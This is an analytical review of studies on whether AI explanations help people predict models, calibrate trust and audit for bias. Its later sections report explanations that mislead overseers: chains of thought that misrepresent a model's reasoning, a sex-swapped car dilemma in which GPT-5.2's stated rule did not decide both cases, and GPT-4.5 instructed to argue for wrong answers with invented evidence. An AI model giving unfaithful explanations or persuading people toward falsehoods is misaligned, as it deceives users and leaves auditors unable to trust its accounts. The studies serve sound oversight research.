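In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) used the before-and-after design to test which explanations helped 32 undergraduates predict the outputs of two small neural networks. One network judged whether a movie review was positive, and the other whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Algorithms separate from the networks produced most of the explanations. The researchers balanced the test so that the networks were right half the time, so students couldn't succeed just by knowing the correct answer.

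Only two of the explanation methods clearly helped people predict the model. LIME, which lists an input's most influential features with a weight for each, raised their accuracy on the income data by about 11 points. A method that shows the most similar case the network has learned raised their accuracy on altered inputs by about 10. Both estimates have margins of error of around 9 points, and they were the only significant results among twenty comparisons, where one would be expected by chance. Even for much simpler systems, 2,166 predictions gave only weak evidence that explanations help people predict a model.

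The students' opinions did little to show which explanations were useful. The students rated, on a seven-point scale, how well each explanation showed why the system had reached its answer. For the movie reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in prediction accuracy of somewhere between −3 and +5 points. A method that combined several kinds of explanation got some of the highest ratings but did not clearly improve predictions.

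In one case, the network classed the review "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. One method explained this with a single word, "bittersweet", whose presence was enough to make a positive classification very likely. The explanation didn't cover what would happen without that word, which students needed to know to predict the network's response to an altered review. The altered review replaced "bittersweet" with "teary" and changed two other words, and the network classed it as negative. After seeing explanations of various kinds, students predicted this correctly in only 7 of 13 attempts.

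### What participants took from GPT-4's explanations

Participants in Hong and Roth's study wrote down the reasons for their predictions. One participant who predicted well had read in GPT-4's explanation that programs such as the National School Lunch Program give free or cheaper lunches to eligible students. The participant inferred that few American students are guaranteed a lunch at school, and used this to predict GPT-4's next answer. Participants did best when an explanation stated a criterion like this and the follow-up question clearly fell under it.

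Explanations could do little to improve predictions when the follow-up was nearly a paraphrase of the first question, because people had already predicted that GPT-4 would repeat its answer and were usually right. For example, an explanation that Washington's National Zoo does not currently keep harbor seals only confirmed what one participant already expected. This may be why accuracy barely changed on questions with a changed quantity, where it started at 82%.

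A model's answer is harder to predict when the follow-up question changes a condition that the explanation doesn't discuss. GPT-4 had explained that a dealer could buy a Boeing 737-800 "if all conditions align". The follow-up changed the conditions, and the participant was unsure whether GPT-4 would still answer yes. The Oscars item has the same difficulty. GPT-4's explanation gave the statuettes' shape, weight and purpose as objections. The follow-up resolves only the first two, so a reader can't tell which objection GPT-4 would drop.

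The person puzzling over the Boeing knew that the explanation had not settled the matter. Explanations do the most damage when a vivid detail seems to settle it. Hong and Roth give the example of a participant who abandoned a correct guess for a wrong one. GPT-4 had compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and the participant concluded that it would judge police officers to be in danger. The inference was sensible, but the comparison did not determine what GPT-4 said next.

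Hong and Roth chose these cases as illustrations and don't say how common each pattern was. Their instructions also suggested ways to reason, such as expecting the same answer under the same conditions and the opposite answer under opposite conditions, so some participants may have been repeating that advice. The written reasons are better evidence of how a prediction can go wrong than of how people reason without coaching.

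### Which sentences a model's reasoning depends on

Readers may also misjudge how the parts of an explanation fit together. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested this using chains of thought that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 3 32B wrote for school arithmetic problems. Eighty native English speakers with university degrees answered 50 multiple-choice questions. For each question, they read a chain of thought up to a target sentence and chose which of four earlier sentences had influenced it.

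The researchers established influence by deletion. They removed one earlier sentence, left the rest in place, and had the model write the next sentence again. The model always chose its most likely words, so random variation could not affect the result. Let $T$ be the text before the target sentence, $T \setminus c$ the same text without sentence $c$, and $M(q, T)$ the sentence that the model writes next when given problem $q$ and text $T$. Sentence $c$ influenced the target if

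$$M(q, T \setminus c) \not\approx M(q, T)$$

An option $c$ influenced the target sentence if the model writes something with a different meaning once $c$ is removed. Another language model rated how similar the old and new sentences were, and Levy and colleagues used only cases where the two were nearly equivalent or nearly unrelated. In every question, exactly one of the four options had influenced the target. Participants even saw how the target sentence would have begun without that option.

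Participants picked the right option 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and nobody reached 50%. Technical education, experience with AI and extra time spent on a question made no difference.

Agreement among participants was not a reliable guide to the right answer either. On 25 of the 50 questions, at least half of the participants chose the same option, and that option was right 10 times, or 40%. Levy and colleagues give this figure in the body of their paper but 42% in the abstract, which is impossible because it would mean 10.5 correct answers. Guessing would get about six right, so the majority did somewhat better than chance, though with so few questions the difference could be luck.

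The paper's sample question raises doubts about what the test measures, so these results may be weaker evidence than they seem against following a model's reasoning by reading it. In the sample problem, James runs three 60-meter sprints, three times a week, and the problem asks for his weekly total. The target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct option is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," but most readers would probably choose another option, which restates the numbers in the problem, including the 60 meters.

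The restated numbers don't count as an influence because the model can still read them in the original problem after the restatement is deleted. The filler phrase counts because, without it, the model starts its next sentence differently ("So first, maybe I should find ..."). This different wording may not change how the model solves the problem, and the test did not check whether the final answer changed.

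Other questions in the paper have the same weakness. In one, a model works out the price of 16 glasses and then writes "Wait, is that right?" Most participants traced this doubt to the sentence that calculates the discount, but the correct option was the opening line, "Okay, let's see." In another, the target sentence multiplies Seattle's 20 sheep by four to get Charleston's number. Most participants chose the sentence stating that Charleston has four times as many sheep, but the model repeats that fact a few sentences later, so deleting the first mention had no effect. Participants did better in some cases where the influential sentence contained something the target sentence clearly needed. For example, most saw that "Let me calculate 25% of 16" led to "So, 16 divided by 4 is 4."

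So the 29% does not measure how much of a model's reasoning people understand. Much of the difficulty may come from the model's sensitivity to wording and from repeated facts, neither of which a reader could be expected to see. Levy and colleagues could reply that this supports their argument, because if "Okay, let's see" matters more than the arithmetic, the text does not work the way a human reader assumes. *State over Tokens* (2025) similarly argues that the meaning people find in reasoning text can differ from how the model uses it.

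Overseers who treat a model's explanation as a record of how it reached its answer should take this result seriously. The result is much less informative for those who only want to predict the model's answer to a similar problem, because no participant had to make such a prediction.

Participants also did much better on DeepSeek-R1 than on Qwen, answering 38% of the questions correctly compared with 21%. The Qwen score is below chance because participants shared expectations about how an argument runs, and for Qwen those expectations tended to lead them away from the right option.

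### Wrong mental models of game-playing agents

*Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) provides better evidence that wrong mental models persist. It describes an experiment with the strategy game StarCraft 2, from an explainable AI program run by DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. Players defended a base with two groups of marines and could hand one group over to an AI agent. The agent was useful in some situations and harmful in others, so players had a strong reason to learn when it helped.

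The researchers had deliberately planted the agent's failures, so they knew the true rule. In one version, whenever an enemy was in the bottom left of the map and the number of marines was odd, the agent stopped shooting and just walked toward the enemy. A separate causal model of the agent's behavior generated the explanations, so they were not self-explanations like a chatbot's.

Players had 50 to 100 hours of experience with the game and arrived with firm ideas about how a game AI behaves. Some saw a few bad failures and decided the agent was terrible. Others read elaborate motives into simple behavior. One player believed the agent was going for the biggest enemy when it was attacking whichever was nearest. Some understood a correct explanation and still rejected it, on the grounds that no human would fail that way.

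Players benefited from seeing striking examples of good and bad behavior side by side, each explained consistently in the language of the game. They also repeatedly read explanations aloud and reflected on what they meant before exploring the agent's other actions on their own. Their mental models and scores then improved, and some began to lure enemies out of the bottom left of the map so that the agent would keep fighting. Druce and colleagues found no evidence of significant improvement without explanations.

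This result is more encouraging than the study of GPT-4, but the conditions were unusually favorable. The explanations were correct, the failures followed a fixed rule, and an experimenter guided each player through the material. Players got contrasting examples, narratives and coaching, none of which an overseer gets from reading one paragraph from a chatbot. Because the players got all three together, the study can't show which helped most.

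Earlier in the program, an agent had misled the researchers themselves. It played Amidar, an old video game set in a maze, and seemed to dodge enemies by turning into a side street at the last moment. The researchers wanted to explain that the agent turned because of the enemy, which implies that it would have gone another way without the enemy. But when they removed enemies or moved the player to another part of the maze, the agent's score collapsed. It had memorized good moves for familiar situations and had no general rule about enemies.

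### Common sense, first answers and general rules

Several of these errors come from filling gaps with human common sense. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that when a step is missing from a model's reasoning, readers assume it was too obvious to mention and don't ask whether the unstated premise is justified. This is usually harmless, but it misleads readers when the model doesn't share the premise, as when a model doesn't class pigs as omnivores. The StarCraft players also used common sense to decide which explanations to believe, so they dismissed true accounts of mistakes that no human would make. People may also expect a system to recognize what they recognize. Alqaraawi and colleagues' participants predicted that the image classifier would be right in 67% of cases, but it was right in only 43%.

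The evidence for anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first answer, is more mixed. Participants in Hong and Roth's study did well on the kinds of follow-up where the model mostly kept its answer. They scored between 36% and 58% on the kinds where, across the full question set, the answer changed about half the time. This is consistent with participants predicting that the model would repeat its answer, although those questions may also have been harder in other ways. The models that Mayne and colleagues used as predictors often made the opposite mistake, predicting a change when the answer stayed the same. Perhaps the direction of the error depends on how much the task's wording draws attention to the difference between the two inputs.

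Explanations seem to make judges rely less on a model's first answer, at least when the judges are models themselves. After reading GPT-4's explanations, the judges repeated its first answer less often in 26 of 28 conditions. The drop reached 30 points when that answer was wrong. Hong and Roth count this as a clear improvement, but the judge's task is to predict the model, which may make the same mistake on the next question. Explanations sometimes had the opposite effect. When GPT-4.1 read Llama 3.3's post-hoc explanations of wrong answers, it became slightly more likely to repeat those answers on five of the seven kinds of follow-up.

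People also anchor on their first impression of a whole system. In *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance in Explainable AI*, Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2021) had participants use a video-recognition tool to check whether cooks were following kitchen rules. Participants who saw the tool's strengths first relied on it too much and made more errors, though they understood better what it could do. Those who saw its weaknesses first made fewer errors but underestimated it. Later explanations may not correct these impressions. Bauer et al. (2023) found that explanations change users' mental models, but with a bias toward confirming existing beliefs, so misconceptions can persist and even accumulate.

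The last mechanism is treating the reason for one answer as a general rule. The participant who reasoned from mail carriers to police officers did this, and so did the researchers who saw a strategy in the Amidar agent's turns. This is hard to avoid because an explanation of one case helps predict other cases only if it generalizes. Vafa and colleagues collected 19,000 examples of people generalizing from a model's right and wrong answers, and found consistent patterns that a computer can learn to predict. If people generalize from explanations in similarly consistent ways, human reviewers may make the same wrong predictions as each other, as the model predictors did.

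People who draw a rule from single cases can also overestimate how well they understand the model. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) asked people without technical training to play private lenders. A model estimated each borrower's risk of default, and shaded cells in a table showed how much each fact about the borrower had contributed to the estimate. In a supervised study with 40 people and an online study with 107, participants felt they understood the model less well after the researchers tested their understanding. Hong and Roth's participants rated their confidence before each prediction, and the procedure included no feedback on whether their earlier predictions had been right. Their average confidence of 4.38 out of 5 may therefore be the kind that falls when people have to apply what they think they understand.

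## How explanations affect trust calibration

By the end of Hong and Roth's study, participants were much more confident in their predictions of GPT-4 but hardly more accurate. Such overconfidence does harm when people act on it, for example by using an answer they would otherwise have checked.

Trust is calibrated when people rely on a system as much as its reliability warrants. For individual answers, this means accepting the right ones and rejecting the wrong ones. Measuring it requires both the share of right answers that people accept and the share of wrong answers that they accept. The gap between these shares shows how well people can tell right answers from wrong ones.

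A single trust rating can't show how well a reviewer tells right answers from wrong ones. Suppose two reviewers each see 100 answers, 50 of them right. One accepts 30 right answers and 30 wrong ones, which is no better than chance. The other accepts all 50 right answers and only 10 wrong ones. Both accept 60 answers, and both might rate their trust in the system at 5 out of 7.

People's ratings of an AI system can also differ from how much they rely on it. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behavior, and point out that people may rely on a system for reasons other than trust, such as saving time. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, by Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), some participants talked to an AI assistant that had argued for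 the wrong answer four times in a row, and they learned the correct answer each time. They later rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, but 61% of them still adopted its answer to the fifth question.

Acceptance rates have a weakness too, because some people would have chosen the same answer without the AI. As one remedy, Ibrahim and colleagues describe recording each person's answer before they see the AI's, then counting how often they switch. Not all experiments do this, so some acceptance rates include agreement that the AI didn't cause.

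### Predicting an answer and judging whether it is right

Predicting what a model will answer is a different task from judging whether the answer is right. Someone who learns that a model treats elephants as weighing one pound can predict many of its answers about elephants, but will rely on very few of them. A physics teacher can mark a model's exam answers without being able to predict its next one. In most user studies of explanations, participants see a finished answer and decide whether to accept it, so the results don't show whether they could predict the model's answers any better.

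When people have more answers than they can check, their predictions about the model affect which answers they trust. A supervisor who reads that a model approved an insurance claim because the repair bill matched the photographs may stop checking claims that include a bill and photographs. If the model doesn't consistently check that the two match, the supervisor will let wrong decisions through.

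Experiments on trust mostly don't capture this, because participants are asked about one answer at a time. The nearest evidence comes from *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), in which 308 people answered hard factual questions with help from an AI and said whether they would want to ask it a follow-up question. When the AI gave no explanation, 71% said yes if its answer was right and 65% if it was wrong. Adding an explanation lowered both figures to 28%, so people who saw one were no more inclined to follow up on a wrong answer than on a right one.

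### Chains of thought on hard science problems

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* tested whether explanations help people judge answers they can't easily work out themselves. The participants were high school graduates, and the problems came from the entrance exam for India's elite engineering colleges. Each participant saw eight answers from the model DeepSeek-R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each one they judged correctly.

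The researchers put 25 people in each of five groups. One group saw only the model's answer. Each of the other four also saw the model's chain of thought, a summary of it, an argument that the answer was right, or arguments for and against the answer. Other models wrote the summaries and arguments.

The paper gives precision and recall for each group. Precision here means the share of accepted answers that were right, which is not the same as simulation precision. Recall is the share of right answers that participants accepted. Because half of the answers were right, these two figures also determine $W$, the share of wrong answers that participants accepted. With $P$ for precision and $R$ for recall,

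$$P = \frac{R}{R + W}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad W = \frac{R\,(1-P)}{P}$$

For the group that saw only the answer, precision was 0.533 and recall 0.609, which gives a $W$ of about 0.53. The table shows the same calculation for all five groups. The paper also lists acceptance rates directly, and they differ from the calculated values by less than 1.5 points.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap (points) | Accepted answers that were wrong |
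|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 8 | 47% |
| Chain of thought | 76% | 55% | 21 | 42% |
| Summary of the chain of thought | 65% | 52% | 13 | 45% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 17 | 44% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 21 | 41% |

The researchers conclude that chains of thought and one-sided arguments are "persuasive but not informative", because they lead people to accept more answers, right or wrong. Their figures don't fit this well. People who saw the chain of thought accepted 15 percentage points more of the right answers and only 2 points more of the wrong ones. They were as good at telling right answers from wrong ones as people who saw arguments for and against. The description fits the one-sided argument somewhat better, but that still raised acceptance of right answers by 14 points, compared with 5 for wrong answers.

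The researchers also state in the paper's introduction that chains of thought and post-hoc explanations significantly increased false trust compared with no explanation. They define false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong, but the last column of the table shows that this share was highest in the group without explanations. In a footnote, they attribute this result to the participants' limited knowledge, but they had chosen those participants because their knowledge was limited.

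False trust is an awkward measure. The one-sided argument led people to accept more wrong answers, yet false trust fell from 47% to 44% because they also accepted many more right ones. The measure also depends heavily on how often the AI is right. If DeepSeek-R1 had been right 95% of the time and people had accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as they did, false trust would have been about 4% in every group. A hospital that wants to know how many of a model's wrong diagnoses its doctors would accept needs the share of wrong answers accepted.

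None of these differences is very reliable. Each rate rests on about 100 judgments, so the margin of error for the difference between two groups is about 14 points, even before accounting for the fact that each person made several judgments. The 15-point rise in right answers accepted barely exceeds that margin. The drop in wrong answers accepted from 53% to 47%, which is the main evidence for showing both sides, is well within it. The improvement in the gap from 8 to 21 points is also within its margin of about 19 points. So the study doesn't establish whether chains of thought inform people.

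Participants also said whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said 57% of the chains of thought had, compared with 83% of the one-sided arguments, which a different model had written after the fact. They accepted 87% of answers when they found the chain of thought helpful and 36% when they didn't. The published figures imply that 45% of the answers were wrong when participants found the chain of thought helpful, and 56% when they didn't. Participants therefore treated a chain of thought that seemed unhelpful as a very strong sign that the answer was wrong, when it was only a slight one.

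### Logic questions and visual puzzles

Explanations helped much more in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026). Eighty students with backgrounds in science and engineering answered ten logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test. All of them saw ChatGPT-5's answers, six of which were right and four wrong. One group saw only those answers, while the others also saw the model's explanation, a human expert's explanation, or the probability the model gave to each option.

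Cohen and colleagues counted how often people rejected a wrong answer and then chose the right one, which they call recovery, rather than how many wrong answers people accepted. Recovery is a stricter test than rejection alone, because someone can see that the model is wrong and still pick another wrong option.

| Shown with the model's answer | Agreed when the model was right | Recovered when it was wrong | Overall accuracy |
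|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

People who read the model's explanations did better on both counts, so the explanations can't simply have made them more trusting. They were also the only group to outperform the model, which was right 60% of the time. The experts' explanations helped much less, so having more to read doesn't account for the result.

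The recovery figures are less certain than the accuracy figures. Cohen and colleagues report the same test statistic for both, which looks like a copying error. With the explanations, recovery rose from 22 of 80 cases to 38 of 80, a difference of 20 points with a margin of error of at least 15. People still failed to recover from more than half of the model's mistakes.

Most of this would not have shown up in a trust questionnaire. Average trust ranged from 3.8 to 4.45 out of 5 in the three groups that saw more than the answer, and the differences were not significant. The group that saw probabilities reported slightly more trust than the group that saw expert explanations, but answered fewer questions correctly.

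The same researchers got different results with visual puzzles, in which people work out the missing panel in a grid of shapes. In one study, 27 students answered each puzzle, saw an AI's answer, and then saw an explanation. Some explanations were text from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and others were heat maps from an image model. Accuracy rose from 37% to 50% after students saw the AI's answer, and was 49% after they saw the explanation. Their confidence stayed level after the answer but rose after the explanation.

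A larger study with 100 students compared groups, as the LSAT study had. Those who read Claude's explanations agreed with 84% of its right answers and recovered from 16% of its wrong ones. Those who saw probabilities from the image model agreed with 76% and recovered from 38%. The difference in recovery fell just short of statistical significance.

Cohen and colleagues suggest that verbal explanations suit verbal problems. An LSAT question gives the whole argument in the text, so a reader can check each step of an explanation against it. With a visual puzzle, the reader has to turn a sentence about rotating triangles back into shapes before checking it. This is sensible, but the studies also used different models, and ChatGPT-5 may have written better explanations than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Nobody has tested both kinds of problem with the same model.

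### Explanations that hide a bad input

An explanation can describe a system accurately and still make its errors harder to notice. The evidence comes from *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026), but two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, made all 2,730 judgments in its experiments, and no people took part. The same models had also written the explanations, which described a separate program rather than the models themselves. The program forecasts a household's weekly electricity use, and the models worked from a list of how much each input had contributed to the forecast.

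In the most important experiment, the researchers corrupted the program's inputs by making past electricity use look unusually low in the cold season and unusually high in the warm season, so the forecasts were no longer trustworthy. The judges saw the inputs and the forecast, sometimes with an explanation listing each input's contribution, and classified each forecast as reliable or unreliable. They caught 30% of the corrupted cases without the explanation and 15% with it.

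Even without explanations, the judges called 95% of the sound forecasts and 70% of the corrupted ones reliable. With explanations, those figures rose to 98% and 85%. The gap fell from 25 percentage points to 13, so the judges were worse at telling sound forecasts from corrupted ones. This decline was clearer than any in the study of science problems.

The explanations correctly described which inputs had driven the forecast but left out that those inputs made no sense for the time of year. A reader deciding whether to rely on a forecast needs that warning more than an accurate account of the calculation, so a faithful explanation doesn't by itself ensure calibrated trust.

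Another experiment tested whether the content of an explanation mattered. The judges estimated how large a forecast's error would be, and some saw an explanation that belonged to a different week. Average confidence was 3.81 out of 5 with no explanation, 3.95 with the real one and 3.90 with the mismatched one, while accuracy stayed between 45% and 48%. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the mere presence of text raised confidence. The evidence is thin, because the rise with mismatched text just missed statistical significance. The explanations also did not reliably help the judges predict how the forecast would change if its inputs changed. Accuracy was 58% with explanations and 53% without.

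Language models may be more or less easily reassured than people. Lukassen and colleagues suspect that people would do worse because fluent writing sways them more, but the study had no human participants.

### What feedback about outcomes changes

People can also judge an assistant by its record if they find out how its advice turned out. Jones and colleagues tested how much this matters. Their participants, mostly students, first answered 30 questions about science, probability, logic and general facts. They then discussed five of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which was told to argue for a particular answer and allowed to invent evidence.

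For the first four questions, the assistant argued either always for the right answer or always for a wrong one. Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation and others did not. In the largest experiment with students, the fifth question was the one each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the assistant always argued against that answer. The table shows how many participants it persuaded to abandon their correct answer.

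| | Assistant right four times | Assistant wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Participants learned the correct answers | 67% | 21% |
| Participants did not learn them | 38% | 48% |

With feedback, people relied much less on the assistant that had been wrong. Without it, they showed no sign of noticing its errors, and the difference between 38% and 48% could easily be due to chance. Earlier experiments used a fifth question that participants were unsure about. On that question, without feedback, the assistant persuaded 90% of people if it had always been right and 89% if it had always been wrong. With feedback, the figures were 95% and 61%.

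These assistants were told to argue for a particular answer, so their arguments differ from a model's sincere attempt to explain an answer. Participants also had no financial reason to get the answers right, which may have made them easier to persuade. But the experiments show that people can read four unsound arguments in a row without becoming more wary of the fifth.

Feedback can also lead people to trust a system when it is wrong. Among people who knew that the assistant had been right four times out of four, 67% gave up a correct answer as a result of trusting it, compared with 38% of people who had not learned its record. Trusting the assistant was reasonable given that record, but people couldn't know from it whether the assistant was right this time. If a system rarely errs, its well-earned reputation could make the rare error harder to catch.

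People can also learn from feedback without an explanation. Some participants saw only a one-line hint naming an answer. When they received feedback, 25% followed the final hint if earlier hints had been right, compared with 6% if they had been wrong. Conversation made the assistant more persuasive, with 42% adopting its final answer compared with 17% for the hints, but there was no clear sign that conversation helped people learn whether to trust it.

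Experienced people who work with several systems may learn more about when to trust them. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran trivia tournaments in which 23 expert players worked with AI teammates. Players answered a question themselves, saw two AI answers with explanations and confidence scores, and then gave a final answer. They also saw how the systems performed from round to round. When the two AI answers conflicted, teams picked the right one 27% of the time at first and 75% later. The subject matter changed between rounds, which may account for some of the improvement.

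### Explanations that readers can check

To judge a particular answer, a reader needs something in the explanation that would look different if the answer were wrong. Sources can provide this, and so can contradictions within the explanation. Fluency doesn't, because models write just as smoothly in support of wrong answers.

Kim and colleagues tested explanations and source links using yes/no and either/or questions that most people get wrong, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Participants saw the AI's answer alone, with an explanation, with links to three sources, or with both. The AI was right half the time.

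| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% |
| Explanation and sources | 80% | 77% |

People accepted wrong answers more often than right ones in the first row because the researchers had picked questions on which intuition misleads. Explanations raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers. Sources raised acceptance of right answers by 6 points and cut acceptance of wrong ones by 10. When people saw an explanation along with the sources, they accepted wrong answers almost as often as when they saw the answer alone.

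Of the 308 participants, 189 didn't click on any source. When the AI was wrong, people who clicked still accepted its answer 63% of the time. They got the question right the other 37% of the time, compared with 24% for people who had links but ignored them. More careful people may be more likely to click, so reading the sources may not explain the whole difference.

The links in this experiment led to real pages that were relevant and mostly accurate. Chatbots sometimes cite pages that don't support their answers, or that don't exist. Such links could make trust less well calibrated, since some participants wrote that they found an answer more credible simply because it came with sources.

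People usually accepted wrong answers even when the explanation contradicted itself. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers happened to do so. The one about Brazil answered "yes" but gave the country's population as about 213 million out of 430 million for the continent, which simple arithmetic shows is roughly half. People accepted 70% of the wrong answers that came with a contradictory explanation, compared with 83% when the explanation was consistent. Those three questions may also have been easier to doubt for other reasons, so the contradictions may not explain the whole difference.

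The trivia players paid attention to the wrong features too. Gor and colleagues measured which properties of an explanation correlated with the answer being correct and which correlated with players choosing it. Coherent reasoning and a good grasp of the question were among the best signs that an answer was correct, but players were swayed more by quotations and by wording that resembled the question. Tying claims to specific evidence in the question was the only property among the strongest on both lists. One team abandoned its own answer because one AI's explanation cited the text of the question more convincingly than the other's, and the new answer was right.

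Checking also takes some knowledge of the subject. Jones and colleagues pooled their experiments and found that people who were 50% sure of their own answer were about as easy to move toward a true answer as toward a false one. Among people who were 90% sure, arguments for true answers succeeded about 17 percentage points more often than arguments for false ones, mostly because people who were already right could resist a bad argument. In the study of science problems, one-sided arguments raised accuracy from 47% to 61% among people who thought they could solve a problem given time, but only from 47% to 51% among people who couldn't solve it at all. The pattern is only suggestive, because these subgroups are small and chains of thought did help the second group.

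The results suggest that explanations improve calibration when readers can check them and have the time and a reason to do so. This would account for the success with LSAT questions, where everything needed for the check is on the page. It would also account for the benefit of sources and the failure of the forecast explanations, which left out the one fact that mattered. But no experiment has varied how easy an explanation is to check while holding everything else constant.

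As the BLT example showed, even a careful check usually covers only an explanation's claims about the world, not how the model will answer the next question. In a preliminary study by Kim and colleagues, 9 of 16 people thought ChatGPT's explanations described, at least in part, how it had reached its answers. When the facts in an explanation check out, people who read it that way may become more confident that the model follows the stated rule, even when it doesn't.

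## How explanations can mislead an audit

An auditor has to find out whether a system follows the rule that its explanations suggest. Usually the auditor wants evidence that the system applies a permitted rule and ignores forbidden factors such as sex or race. For example, a lending model may weigh income and debt, but its answer must stay the same if only the applicant's sex changes.

Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *The Bouncer Problem*, turn this into a definition. They divide each input into a legitimate part $x_l$ and a forbidden part $x_d$. A classifier $C$ is legitimate if

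$$C(x_l, x_d) = C(x_l, x_d') \quad \text{for all } x_l,\ x_d,\ x_d'$$

The condition applies to pairs of inputs, but an explanation covers only one decision. It can give permitted reasons for rejecting a woman's application without showing whether a man with the same finances would also have been rejected.

Le Merrer and Trédan compare a company that explains its decisions dishonestly to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their skin color but gives each of them a more acceptable reason. Campaigners catch such bouncers by sending testers who differ only in skin color. For each decision, the company can construct an innocent rule that gives the same answer for that person, and explain that rule instead of the real one. Le Merrer and Trédan prove that this is always possible, so no single explanation can rule out discrimination.

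Auditors are still tempted to rely on explanations because getting one takes almost no extra work, while the alternatives take more. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) points out that auditors usually can't see a commercial model's weights or training data, and that comparing decision rates between groups takes many queries per group.

### A dilemma with the sexes swapped

One of the car dilemmas that Mayne and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 shows how an explanation can mislead an auditor. A self-driving car with failed brakes can stay on course and hit a concrete barrier, killing its four passengers: two male doctors, a male executive and another man. Or it can swerve and kill four pedestrians crossing on a red signal: two female doctors, a female executive and another woman. GPT-5.2 chose to stay on course, which kills the men.

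The model explained that both options kill four people, but that swerving would steer the car into people who were not in its path. It wrote that keeping to the current course is generally better when the brakes have failed, and that pedestrians deserve strong protection even if they are crossing illegally.

An auditor with only this transcript would reasonably note that GPT-5.2 follows a rule against swerving into pedestrians. The rule is respectable and fits the answer. The auditor might also take the transcript as evidence that the model ignores sex, since the two groups differed in sex and the explanation did not give this difference as a reason.

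The researchers then put the women in the car and the men on the crossing. All the reasons GPT-5.2 had given still applied, but this time it chose to swerve, and the men died again. Claude Opus 4.5 made the same two choices. It had described the two groups as equivalent in professional and social makeup, and had named the difference between acting and not acting as the key factor. (The body of the paper attributes a phrase about "not taking active measures" to GPT-5.2, but the full transcripts show that Claude wrote it. GPT-5.2 made much the same argument in other words.)

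The swap shows that the stated rule did not decide both cases, but it doesn't quite prove that sex did. Each model answered each version only once, and a model that chose at random would spare the women both times in one attempt out of four. The researchers also picked this pair from about a thousand as an illustration. The explanation would be wrong whether sex or chance decided the choice, but an auditor could find out which by asking each version 50 times. If GPT-5.2 mostly stayed on course with men in the car and mostly swerved with women in it, sex was affecting the choice, whereas an even split on both versions would mean the choice was random.

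A model's explicit denial needs the same check. For example, in the dilemma where GPT-5.2 called its choice arbitrary, it also wrote that choosing by sex would be discrimination.

### Which features the misleading explanations involve

The car dilemma suggests that models hide prejudice behind respectable principles. Mayne and colleagues looked for signs of this across their datasets. They took the highly misleading explanations, those after which all five predictors were wrong, and asked which changed features made them more common. For each feature they calculated a relative risk:

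$$\text{RR} = \frac{P(\text{highly misleading} \mid \text{feature changed})}{P(\text{highly misleading} \mid \text{feature unchanged})}$$

A value of 2 would mean that explanations misled the whole panel twice as often when the two inputs differed in that feature, and a value of 1 would mean that they misled it equally often either way.

One task was to predict from 1994 census data whether a person earned more than $50,000. Changes in education and occupation raised the risk, while sex, race and age had values close to 1. For breast cancer, the riskiest feature was whether the patient had received radiation therapy, at 1.83. In the car dilemmas, contrasts in social status, such as doctors versus criminals, had a value of only about 1.1.

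For the income task, the paper's text gives about 1.4 for education and about 1.25 for occupation, but its chart shows 1.60 and 1.29. An appendix repeats the 1.60, so the higher figures are probably right. The difference doesn't affect the conclusion. If explanations misled the panel on 7% of pairs with the same education, they would mislead it on about 10% of pairs with different education using the lower figure, or about 11% using the higher.

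Mayne and colleagues conclude that the models mainly had trouble explaining how they used the features most relevant to the task, and were not trying to obscure social bias. For example, an explanation may correctly name occupation as the main factor without making clear how much extra education would outweigh it. The data fit this conclusion better than they fit concealment. If models routinely hid their use of race, changing race should have surprised the predictors unusually often, and it didn't.

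But a relative risk near 1 doesn't show that a model ignores race. Suppose explanations mislead the panel on 7% of pairs for reasons unrelated to race, and a hidden effect of race misleads it on another 0.5%. The relative risk would be 1.07, too close to 1 to notice. The comparison also makes race look slightly safer than it is. The paired inputs differ in at most two features, so when race changes, at most one other feature can change too, while pairs with the same race can differ in both education and occupation, the two riskiest features.

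In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white, never-married woman in an executive job earned more than $50,000. It called her occupation the dominant factor and openly discussed the pay gap between women and men, but did not mention race or marital status. When the researchers changed her to a Black, divorced woman with the same job and education, the model's answer changed to no. Because race and marital status changed together, an auditor would need to test two more versions, each with only one of the changes, to tell whether one or both made the difference. Without those tests, the frank discussion of sex could easily lead the auditor to assume that the model would have mentioned race too if it had mattered.

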